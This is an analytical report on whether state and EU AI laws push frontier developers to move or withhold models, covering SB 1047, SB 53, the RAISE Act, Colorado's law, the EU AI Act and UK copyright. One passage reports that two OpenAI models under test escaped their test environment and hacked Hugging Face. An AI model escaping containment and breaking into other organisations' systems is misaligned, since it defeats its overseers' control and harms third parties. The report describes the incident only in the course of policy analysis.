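In a letter to Wiener on 21 August 2024, OpenAI predicted that SB 1047 would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". It did not estimate how many would leave, or say that it would leave itself. It wanted Congress to regulate frontier models instead. A federal law with the same duties would have cost OpenAI as much as SB 1047, but companies could not have avoided it by moving to Texas.

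The letter also quoted Zoe Lofgren, a California congresswoman, who saw a risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release models in the state. The Digital Insider's *OpenAI warns California's AI bill threatens US innovation* repeated a claim from unnamed sources that OpenAI had paused the expansion of its San Francisco offices because of the uncertainty. If true, this is the only change in behaviour linked to the bill, and it would be easy to reverse.

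According to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*, Wiener replied that leaving California would make no sense because the bill covered any company doing business in the state, wherever the company was located.

The bill defines a developer as a person who performs the initial training of a covered model. No clause makes coverage depend on where a company is based or trains its models, or on whether it does business in California. Wiener was right that a company could not escape the bill by moving. Incorporating elsewhere would have helped even less, since OpenAI, like many large American companies, was already incorporated in Delaware.

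A state's power is limited even when its statute sets no limits. California courts presume that the state's laws do not govern conduct wholly outside it, and the US Constitution restricts lawsuits against companies with no ties to the state. If OpenAI had moved its staff and training to Texas but kept its Californian customers, the duties that applied before release would almost certainly still have bound it. The duties that applied before training would have been easier to contest. If it had also stopped serving California, it would probably have been beyond the state's reach, but it would have lost a market of 39 million people. Staying in San Francisco and withholding its models from Californians would not have exempted it, because the bill also covered internal use.

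Wiener therefore overstated what the text guaranteed, but he was broadly right about any developer that wanted to keep selling in California.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, so the threats to leave were never tested. Senator Scott Wiener's office called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. Newsom said he objected because a bill aimed only at the largest models could miss dangerous smaller ones. It is unknown how much the threats to leave influenced him.

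### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations but has no minimum training cost, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

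A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. The law protects employees who report dangers. It does not require an outside audit or let the state block a model.

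New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter than California's SB 53. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

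| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
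| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company subject to the law's heavier duties. Delaying a 100-megawatt data centre by a year would cost $500 million or more, so a developer would save money by accepting that delay to escape the fines only if it expected about 500 maximum fines.

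Besides risking fines, a company has to pay staff to prepare the reports, and it may dislike making them public, as Uber did when it took its test cars out of California. But the major AI developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, as the legislature noted in SB 53, so the law mostly required them to continue doing so and to keep their promises.

Moving to another state is also becoming less useful. The RAISE Act covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so a San Francisco company cannot avoid it by having no office there. Illinois has its own frontier safety law, and *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, ranks it with California's and New York's as the strongest in the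 country. New York weakened its law until it roughly matched California's, rather than undercutting California for fear of losing companies.

### What the developers did

OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco, Google in Mountain View and Meta in Menlo Park, and much of their research staff works in the same area. The largest training sites are elsewhere. Amazon built Anthropic's cluster in Indiana, OpenAI's best-known site is in Texas, and xAI's is in Tennessee. Work on all three began before SB 53 existed, and power and land are much easier to get in those places than around San Francisco. A law that applied only to training inside California would therefore miss some of the largest runs, even if no company moved anything in response.

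Elon Musk is a partial exception among the owners. He announced in 2024 that SpaceX, which later bought xAI, would move its headquarters from California to Texas. He blamed a law about what schools tell parents about a child's gender identity. A month later he publicly supported SB 1047.

The most serious talk of OpenAI leaving California had little to do with AI safety law. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that executives had discussed moving out of the state if it blocked the company's restructuring, which would turn its commercial arm into a more conventional for-profit company. OpenAI denied planning to leave. Because OpenAI's parent is a non-profit, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had power over the restructuring through his role supervising charitable assets. When he agreed not to oppose it that October, he announced that OpenAI had committed to staying in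 California. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had told Bonta that the company would not threaten to leave if the state sued.

Developers split over SB 53 before it passed. Anthropic supported it, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Newsom warning of a "patchwork of state rules" and asking him to harmonise California's rules with national and global standards. SB 53 does this to a small extent, since the state may let developers meet the law's incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule.

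In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. In July, two models it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI did not have to disclose the incident. Most kinds of incident that developers must report under SB 53 involve death, injury or catastrophic damage, and a theft of data involves none of these. OpenAI wants the law to cover models still in training or testing, and to require developers to monitor them for attempts to break into other organisations' systems.

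Anthropic went further in a 15 October letter to Newsom, which Stanciuc (2026) describes in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*. Newsom had set up a working group in September to propose stronger AI safety laws. Anthropic suggested that independent evaluators report dangers to the attorney general, who could ask a court to halt a model's release, internal use or further development. It also proposed placing outside auditors inside the leading companies and paying them from a state-run fund that the companies contribute to. OpenAI's recommendations, sent five days later, supported shutdown controls and auditors but not court orders.

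Shutdown controls and outside auditors were both in SB 1047, which OpenAI had opposed two years earlier. It mainly argued then that Washington should act first, so the two positions are not strictly contradictory, but they do show that a company's warning about a bill is a poor guide to what it will accept later. Companies may also have selfish reasons to support such rules. OpenAI had an embarrassing incident to answer for, and a new duty is less of a burden for a firm with a large safety staff than for a rival that would have to hire one. Still, companies preparing to leave California would have little reason to ask it for stricter laws.

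### Colorado's law and Palantir's move

Colorado's law, SB 24-205, regulates uses of AI and has no threshold for training compute. As passed in May 2024, it covered "high-risk" systems, which help decide who gets things such as a job, a loan, a home or medical care. It required companies that make or use these systems to take reasonable care to prevent unlawful discrimination. Companies using them also had to assess their effects and tell people when a system contributed to a decision about them. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill but stated reservations and asked the legislature to improve it before it took effect. Legislators postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026 and later revised the law.

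On 17 February 2026 Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for governments and companies, announced in a one-sentence post that it had moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami. Some commentators blamed Colorado's AI law. Complete Colorado (2026) noted that Palantir had compared the law to the European Union's AI Act in its annual report, and argued that policymakers should take notice when such a company leaves.

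The comparison appears in Palantir's *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual report to the US securities regulator. In a passage on the risk of breaking laws in general, Palantir said the European act was likely to impose "onerous obligations". It added that Colorado "has passed a Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence bill introducing state-level oversight", with several provisions similar to those in the European act. It also named California, Utah and Texas as states with their own AI laws. Palantir warned that complying with such laws might be difficult and costly, but did not connect them with the move.

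Companies list risks in these reports partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the lists are long. In the same report, Palantir wrote that "our Colorado headquarters has experienced climate-related events" and mentioned drought, heat waves and wildfires. Anyone who treats the mention of the AI law as evidence of Palantir's motive for leaving would have to consider the climate risks too. The Gazette's *Palantir is leaving Colorado, more will follow* (2026) notes that the previous year's report also raised the AI law, and Palantir stayed in Denver for another year afterward.

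The law's timing and scope are better evidence that it was not the main cause of Palantir's departure. When Palantir left, the law was more than four months from taking effect, and legislators were still arguing about its contents. It also applied to companies "doing business" in Colorado, so moving to Miami would not have changed Palantir's duties towards Coloradans.

Several other motives are plausible. Activists had protested repeatedly at Palantir's Denver headquarters over its work for the immigration authorities, and the Miami Herald's *Anti-ICE protests were a 'risk factor' for tech firm that just moved* found that its annual report listed activist protests as a risk. Len Harris, a union organiser, told CBS News that no single thing had driven Palantir away, and mentioned both the protests and the AI law. Harris had helped organise the protests and so had some reason to credit them.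 Palantir had also moved for partly political reasons before. When it left Silicon Valley for Denver in 2020, its chief executive, Alex Karp, was complaining about Silicon Valley's "monoculture".

Florida's taxes could have attracted Palantir's executives more than the company itself. Florida has no personal income tax, while Colorado's rate is 4.4%, so someone with $100 million of taxable income would save $4.4 million a year by becoming a Florida resident. The corporate rate is higher in Florida, at 5.5% compared with 4.4% in Colorado. But an executive can change residence without moving the headquarters, and The Colorado Sun reported that Karp paid $120 million for a former monastery in Colorado two months before the announcement. Palantir has not given a reason that would settle the question.

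Little seems to have moved at first. Palantir's new headquarters address is a co-working space in Aventura, north of Miami, according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Decamps to Miami Co-Working Space in Surprise Move* (2026). The company still leases its Denver office. Polis, who learned of the move from the announcement, thought that as many as 600 people worked directly or indirectly for Palantir in Colorado. The Denver Gazette's *Palantir exit could deal $178M blow to Colorado economy* reports a projected loss of $178 million in state output, based on an assumption that 90 workers relocate rather than a count of those who have.

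Palantir is not a frontier developer either. Its AI platform connects customers to language models that other companies train, so its departure would not have moved any frontier development even if the law had caused it.

### Overriding state laws from Washington

A company that dislikes a state's AI law can also try to get the federal government to override it, which is much cheaper than moving. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The order cannot override a state law without action by Congress or a court.

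In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a federal framework that would override state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the proposal did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft would also put existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Anthropic's own draft bill would override some state laws too, though the company has said it will rewrite that part.

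None of this had ended the dispute by late 2026. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* described a court fight over Colorado's law that October and noted that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that EPIC, a privacy group, has opposed every federal attempt to override state AI laws since December 2025.

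These attempts make it harder to draw conclusions from companies staying. A developer that expects the federal government to override SB 53 within a year or two has little reason to move because of it, but might move if the law looked permanent.

### How an effect could be detected

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and California's AI industry is growing so fast that even a costly effect could go undetected. If the law reduced investment in the state's AI companies by 1%, the loss would be about $2.2 billion a year, based on the $218 billion they received in 2025. That is more than the estimated yearly loss of American investment in Europe after the GDPR. But OpenAI alone announced a $40 billion funding round in 2025, and a change in the timing of one such deal would hide the loss.

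It is also hard to find companies to compare. Only a handful have both a frontier model and $500 million in revenue. Most of them are in California, and the law also applies to those based elsewhere. Comparing California with Texas would therefore have the same flaw as comparing Europe with America after the GDPR.

OpenAI's presence in San Francisco is weak evidence that SB 53 is harmless, because the company had committed to staying for a different reason. The laws were also softened before they passed, perhaps partly because of threats to leave. Developers accepted SB 53, but they might have responded differently to SB 1047's audits and its ban on risky releases.

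A better test would compare companies within California. If the law pushes work out, the large developers should place a growing share of their new research jobs outside the state after September 2025, while AI companies below the revenue threshold should not. Large companies tend to open distant offices as they grow, so researchers would need to check that this share was following a similar trend in both groups before the law. Internal documents that compare possible sites and estimate the law's cost would be stronger evidence than any public warning.

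New companies have no offices or staff to move, so if strict state laws push frontier development out of California, they should start locating elsewhere well before OpenAI or Google does. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, chose Palo Alto and Tel Aviv in June 2024, a month after the state senate first passed SB 1047. This is weak evidence, because it is one company with well-known founders, and they may have expected a veto.

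## AI model releases delayed or withheld in Europe

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, imposes heavier duties on frontier developers than California's SB 53 does and allows much larger fines. But so little frontier training happens in the EU that a strict law there can drive out few training runs. American developers can more easily withhold their models from Europeans, and they have sometimes done so. Data protection law seems to explain most of those cases, and the AI Act few or none.

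### How the AI Act reaches models made elsewhere

The Act covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). General-purpose models, such as large language models, can do many kinds of task. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model is on the market once it is available in the EU, whether by download, through a cloud service or inside an app. The Act's duties for these models are therefore conditions of access to the EU market. A developer that worked in Paris but sold only to Americans would mostly escape these duties, although the GDPR would still apply.

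The duties depend mainly on how much computing went into training. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. The provider of a general-purpose model must document how it built the model, give information to companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

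The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could do harm on a large scale. The provider must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk if it is as capable as the most advanced models.

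The Act's 10^25 threshold is a tenth of California's, and the Act has no equivalent of California's $500 million revenue test, so its heavier duties reach smaller companies. Bertuzzi (2026), writing for the news service MLex in April, expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. MLex also reported that France and Germany had pushed to raise the threshold to help local firms. The Commission was reviewing it in 2026, but raising it would not make compute a reliable measure of capability. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told the law firm Pinsent Masons that DeepSeek had shown developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute.

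The Act has a gap for models that a developer never sells. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models used for research and development before release. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model also counts as on the market if its developer builds it into its own product, which narrows the gap. But a company that kept a new model inside its American laboratories, and ran no European service on it, would probably have no duties under the Act. Withholding a model from Europe is therefore a reliable legal way to avoid the duties, but moving the company is not.

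### Enforcement since August 2026

The model duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents and access to a model, require the provider to reduce a risk, and have a model withdrawn from the market. The office can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

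For a developer with €10 billion in yearly sales, the maximum fine would be €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. Leaving Europe could still cost more, because the developer would lose €2 billion in revenue every year if a fifth of its sales were European. *AI companies face trans-Atlantic regulatory 'sandwich'* (Bertuzzi and Miller, 2026) likewise argues that the European market is too large and profitable for companies to give up, which pushes them to comply.

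So far, the EU has enforced the AI Act mostly by asking companies questions. The European Commission describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its first choice of tool (*The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*). The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent safety incidents. An open letter that month urged the EU to follow up such requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if needed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

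The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for many "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The rules for AI built into products such as medical devices and toys were postponed until August 2028. The duties for general-purpose models kept their original timetable, according to the National Law Review. The Omnibus also made the AI Office solely responsible for supervising systems that a developer builds on its own model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). The law therefore gave companies that use AI in hiring more time to comply, but did little to change a frontier developer's reasons for releasing or withholding a model.

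### How often models arrived late

The most systematic evidence on withheld releases comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It lists 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026, and checks whether each reached the EU and the UK as soon as it reached the United States.

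| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
| Releases delayed or withheld, Meta | about 26% | about 15% |
| Longest wait for the most capable model of the day | 71 days, for the Claude 3 Opus web app | None |

Almost nine in ten releases therefore reached the EU without a delay. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was only partly delayed in 2024, because European software developers could use it through its programming interface on the same day as Americans. The percentages count a minor update the same as a new flagship model.

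Delays became less common. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in either market. GovAI suggests that the companies had built up their compliance teams and had more reason to sell widely, and that regulators had clarified how data protection law applies to language models. Companies released some models only to selected organisations in 2026, and Anthropic withdrew others because of American export controls. GovAI therefore thinks US national security policy may now be a bigger obstacle for Europeans than regulation.

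### Why they arrived late

GovAI found 68 delays and non-releases. This total apparently counts a model twice if it was late in both places, since 11% of 375 (about 41) and 7% of 375 (about 26) add up to roughly 68. GovAI judged regulation to be the main cause in 56 cases. In nine others, the main cause was another factor, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product.

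Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially for models trained on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video faced more regulatory problems than text models. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or blocked any release. However, the data include only ten months in which the Act's duties for models applied, and none in which the Commission could enforce them. Bertuzzi (2026) thinks some advanced models might now reach the EU a few weeks late while companies finish their compliance work (*EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*).

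The researchers read public sources and chose the most likely main reason for each delay. They call these judgments tentative, and the report did not go through formal peer review. Public explanations often come from the company, which may prefer to blame a regulator than admit that its product isn't ready. Many European policymakers suspect that companies delay launches to make a political point, according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington.

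Outsiders can easily blame the wrong law for a delay, as they did when OpenAI held back ChatGPT's new voice mode from the EU in 2024. Press reports pointed to the AI Act's ban on systems that infer people's emotions. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) noted that the ban covers only workplaces and schools, and that OpenAI released the feature in the EU that October anyway. OpenAI had at first also withheld it from Britain and Switzerland, where the Act doesn't apply.

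GovAI's broad conclusion that regulation was the main cause of most delays would hold unless at least 22 of the 56 judgments were wrong. The types of model affected also fit this explanation, since photographs and voices raise more data protection problems than text does. The split between data protection and other laws is less certain, because a company that complains of "regulatory uncertainty" may have several laws in mind.

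The comparison with Britain is evidence against market size as the cause of the delays. Britain is a much smaller market than the EU and kept most of the GDPR when it left, yet models were delayed there less often. GovAI attributes the difference to the EU's tougher enforcement and slower guidance on how the rules apply to language models. Language may also explain some of the difference, since a product that works only in English is more useful in Britain than in Poland.

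If data protection is the main obstacle, changes to data law should affect release dates more than the AI Act's new timetable does. Markeviciute (2026) reported in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that the European Parliament was considering such changes in July 2026.

### Threats to leave, and what followed

The best-known threat to leave Europe came from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In London on 24 May 2023, he criticised a draft of the AI Act that might have classed ChatGPT as high-risk. He told reporters that OpenAI would try to comply, but would "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't. Two days later, he wrote on Twitter that the company had no plans to leave. OpenAI announced an office in Dublin that September and has since opened others in the EU.

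The final Act sets the separate duties described above for general-purpose models, rather than treating them as high-risk by default. OpenAI had lobbied for a softer law, and its threat to leave may have helped, but several governments and European companies wanted changes too. Altman's reversal therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI would have stayed under the draft he criticised.

In July 2024, Axios' *Meta won't bring future multimodal AI models to EU* reported that Meta would release a version of Llama that could work with images as well as text, but not in the EU. Meta blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". García's *The EU Won't Receive Meta's Next Major AI Models* reported that Meta planned to launch the same models in Britain. Text-only Llama models remained available in the EU. The following April, TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reported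 that the Llama 4 models had not been released in Europe, and that Meta's chatbot had reached the EU 18 months after the United States.

Regulators' involvement is better evidence for a legal cause here than Meta's complaint alone. Ireland's data protection regulator had been questioning Meta's plan to train AI on Facebook and Instagram posts, and Meta paused the plan in June 2024. It began training on European adults' public posts in May 2025, after European regulators gave more guidance.

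Withholding Llama from European developers also cost Meta little direct revenue because it gave the model away, while companies that sell access to their models would lose more. This and Meta's heavy use of personal posts and photographs may partly explain why it had the highest rate of delays in GovAI's data.

The way Meta withheld Llama gave other companies a small incentive to move. Its licence for the multimodal Llama 3.2 models denied rights to individuals living in the EU and companies with their main place of business there, but did not stop Europeans from using products that companies elsewhere built on those models. No EU law required the restriction, but a Berlin start-up that wanted to adapt the models could gain by moving its main place of business to London, although switching to a competing model would usually be much easier.

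Companies were more cooperative about the AI Act's Code of Practice. The code, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's duties for general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral were among the first to sign. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was on the first list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they comply.

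The companies signed before anyone knew how strictly the Commission would enforce the rules, so signing is weak evidence that compliance costs little. Signing does suggest that most leading Western developers expected to keep selling in Europe. They can also ask Washington for help. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that the US government might treat enforcement as an attack on American business.

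### Italy's ChatGPT block

In one case, a regulator rather than the developer cut off access. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023, saying OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a massive scale to train its models. OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time, so it had no European jobs or training to move out. The authority lifted the block in late April after OpenAI added privacy notices, age checks, and a way to object to the use of personal data in training.

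The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied how the block affected programmers. They used public records from GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, to compare Italian users with users in nearby countries. Their first version, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported that Italian developers' output fell by about half for two working days. They replaced it with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which reached a very different conclusion.

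| | April 2023 version | June 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | Over 8,000 | Over 36,000 |
| Comparison countries | Austria and France | Austria, France and Spain |
| Main comparison | Two working days before and after | Four working days before and after |
| Overall result | About 50% fewer users published a software release | No significant change in output, but users closed fewer reported problems |

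The 50% fall was in publishing finished versions of programs, which only about 2.4% of the users in question did on a given day. It appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation. Broader measures of output did not change significantly in either version.

The later version found that less experienced programmers did slightly more work during the block, and that project owners accepted more of their contributions. Experienced users closed fewer reported problems, though that result is only marginally significant. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's wrong answers may have been slowing beginners down, or that the chatbot was a distraction. Another study, *Beyond Code* (2025), estimated an 8.7% fall in Italian programmers' productivity in its short-period sample. Together, the papers don't settle whether the block raised or lowered productivity. Coding models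 have also improved so much since 2023 that blocking one today would probably reduce productivity more.

The evidence that Italians looked for ways around the block is more consistent. In the first version of the study, an index of Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale on the first working day. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, rose by about 10% over the week. These figures cover all internet users in Italy, so they don't show how many people reached ChatGPT this way. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, stayed available throughout, so programmers still had some access to AI.

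### Did European development move?

Most of Europe's best-known AI laboratories have stayed where they were, though some changed owners or gave up competing at the frontier. The most important example is DeepMind, founded in London in 2010. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts that Google bought it in 2014. The laboratory stayed in London under its American owner. The sale came two years before the EU adopted the GDPR and ten years before it adopted the AI Act, so neither law can explain it.

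Mistral has objected to the AI Act but stayed in Paris. Moving to the United States would not have freed it from the Act for models it sold in Europe. Its three founders, who had worked for Google DeepMind and Meta, started the company in 2023 while the EU was still negotiating the law. Mistral lobbied against strict rules for general-purpose models. In July 2025 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined other European business leaders in asking the EU to delay parts of the Act by two years, and the company signed the Code of Practice within weeks. That September it raised €1.7 billion, with the Dutch chip equipment maker ASML as the lead investor.

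The German company Aleph Alpha gave up competing to build the largest models. In November 2023 it announced more than $500 million in funding, although much of that was not ordinary equity investment. Less than a year later its chief executive, Jonas Andrulis, said that having a European language model was not a sufficient business. The company turned to helping governments and firms use AI, including models from other developers. It made this change about a year before the AI Act's model duties applied. Some of its customers may now use American models instead, but Germany lost a competitor without any of the company's researchers or training having to move abroad.

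Foreign laboratories have meanwhile expanded in Europe. OpenAI and Anthropic both do research in London and Zurich, and have offices in EU cities such as Dublin, Paris and Munich. London and Zurich are outside the EU, but recruitment may explain their appeal better than avoiding EU rules does. Google had built large research teams in both cities long before the AI Act, and its rivals could recruit from them. A company with an office in Zurich must also still follow the Act when it sells a model in Germany. Meta's Paris laboratory helped develop the first Llama model in 2023, and two of its researchers then left to help found Mistral.

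### Capital, energy and market size

Europe's shortage of frontier developers is easier to explain by a lack of money than by the AI Act. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round in 2025 was almost twice the $20.9 billion that all European AI companies received from private investors that year. Data protection law has probably discouraged some American investment, as the venture capital studies suggest, but the estimated loss is small compared with that gap. Public money has not closed the gap either. Bruegel's *Catch-up with the US or prosper below the tech frontier?* (2024) argues that the EU's network of publicly funded supercomputers is poorly suited to building AI models.

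Energy also affects where companies build training sites, though probably more through delays than prices. Draghi's 2024 report found that European companies pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. But a year's delay can cost a data centre more than paying double for electricity, so a long wait for a grid connection could keep a training site out of Europe even if the EU repealed the AI Act.

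The EU's roughly 450 million people give American companies a strong reason to comply with its rules and keep selling there. But a European start-up has to deal with different languages and national laws as it expands, while an American one can grow in a large domestic market first. Europe can therefore be an important market without being a good place to build a frontier company. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, notes that openly available models come overwhelmingly from American and Chinese laboratories, and that Europe uses this technology but has little influence over it.

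Britain and Switzerland provide a rough check on how much the AI Act matters, because they have similar energy and investment problems but are outside the EU. Ritchie and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Britain, unlike the EU, had not regulated frontier development. If the AI Act were the main obstacle, independent frontier developers should be appearing in London and Zurich but not in Paris. So far, the leading European developer of general-purpose models is Mistral, which is in Paris. This comparison rests on very few companies, and it can't show much about the GDPR's effect because Britain's data protection law is close to the EU's. The Act might also have more effect on companies founded after its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, most of which are too young to have trained a frontier model.

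## Copyright law and the place where models are trained

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, but its copyright law restricts training more tightly than the EU's does. A company that trains a commercial model in a British data centre needs permission for most of the books, articles and photographs it copies. If it trains the model in Virginia and sells it in Britain, it has so far not needed permission under British law. Because the restriction depends on where training happens, a developer can avoid it without moving any staff.

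### Why location decides

Training a model means copying works several times. When Getty Images sued Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, the company said it had downloaded images from the web, stored them on rented servers, and then made temporary copies in the memory of the training chips. Each step is a separate act of copying, governed by the law of the country where it happens. If a machine in Virginia copies a London photographer's picture, American law applies, even if the developer is British.

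Developers can avoid a country's copyright limits on AI training by moving only the copying abroad. The UK Government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an assessment of possible reforms, reports no known frontier training in British data centres. But people in Britain help develop frontier models, and this work contributed about £2 billion to the economy in 2024. Designing a model's architecture is much less likely to infringe copyright than training it on text, so researchers can stay in London and run the training job on chips overseas. The GDPR, by contrast, covers a firm established in the EU even if it processes personal data elsewhere.

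Countries differ widely in what they let a company copy for commercial training.

| | Commercial training without permission | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Legal since 2019 | The purpose must not be to enjoy the works themselves, and the copying must not unreasonably harm their owners |
| Singapore | Legal since 2021 | The developer must have lawful access to the works, but a contract cannot take the right away |
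| EU | Legal unless the owner opts out | The developer must have lawful access |
| UK | Generally illegal | The data-mining exception covers only non-commercial research |
| US | Depends on "fair use" | Courts weigh the purpose of the copying and the harm to the market, case by case |

American copyright law matters most because so much frontier training happens in the United States, and it is also the least settled. In June 2025, two federal judges in California found that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of books in training. The judge in Meta's case warned that such copying would often be illegal, and ruled for the company largely because the writers who sued offered too little evidence of harm to their sales. Fair use did not cover the pirated books Anthropic collected in a permanent library, and the company settled those claims for $1.5 billion.

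In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used Westlaw's case summaries to train a competing legal search tool. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), so whether developers can legally train generative AI on copyrighted work is still an open question. In *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, Harfield (2026) counted eight new American lawsuits over AI and copyright that month.

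Anthropic's copyright settlement cost about as much as delaying a 300-megawatt data centre by a year would. Copyright liability can therefore be large enough to affect where a developer trains. The $1 million fines under California's SB 53 are too small to do that. But Anthropic paid the settlement in the United States, whose flexible copyright law supposedly attracts developers, and it paid for piracy rather than for training as such.

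### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London in January 2023, alleging that it had copied millions of Getty's images to train Stable Diffusion. Stability accepted that it had used at least some. The High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) shows how work on one model can be spread across countries. Stability was an English company, the original researchers worked at German universities, a non-profit in Hamburg assembled the dataset, and the Amazon computing cluster that Stability provided was outside the UK.

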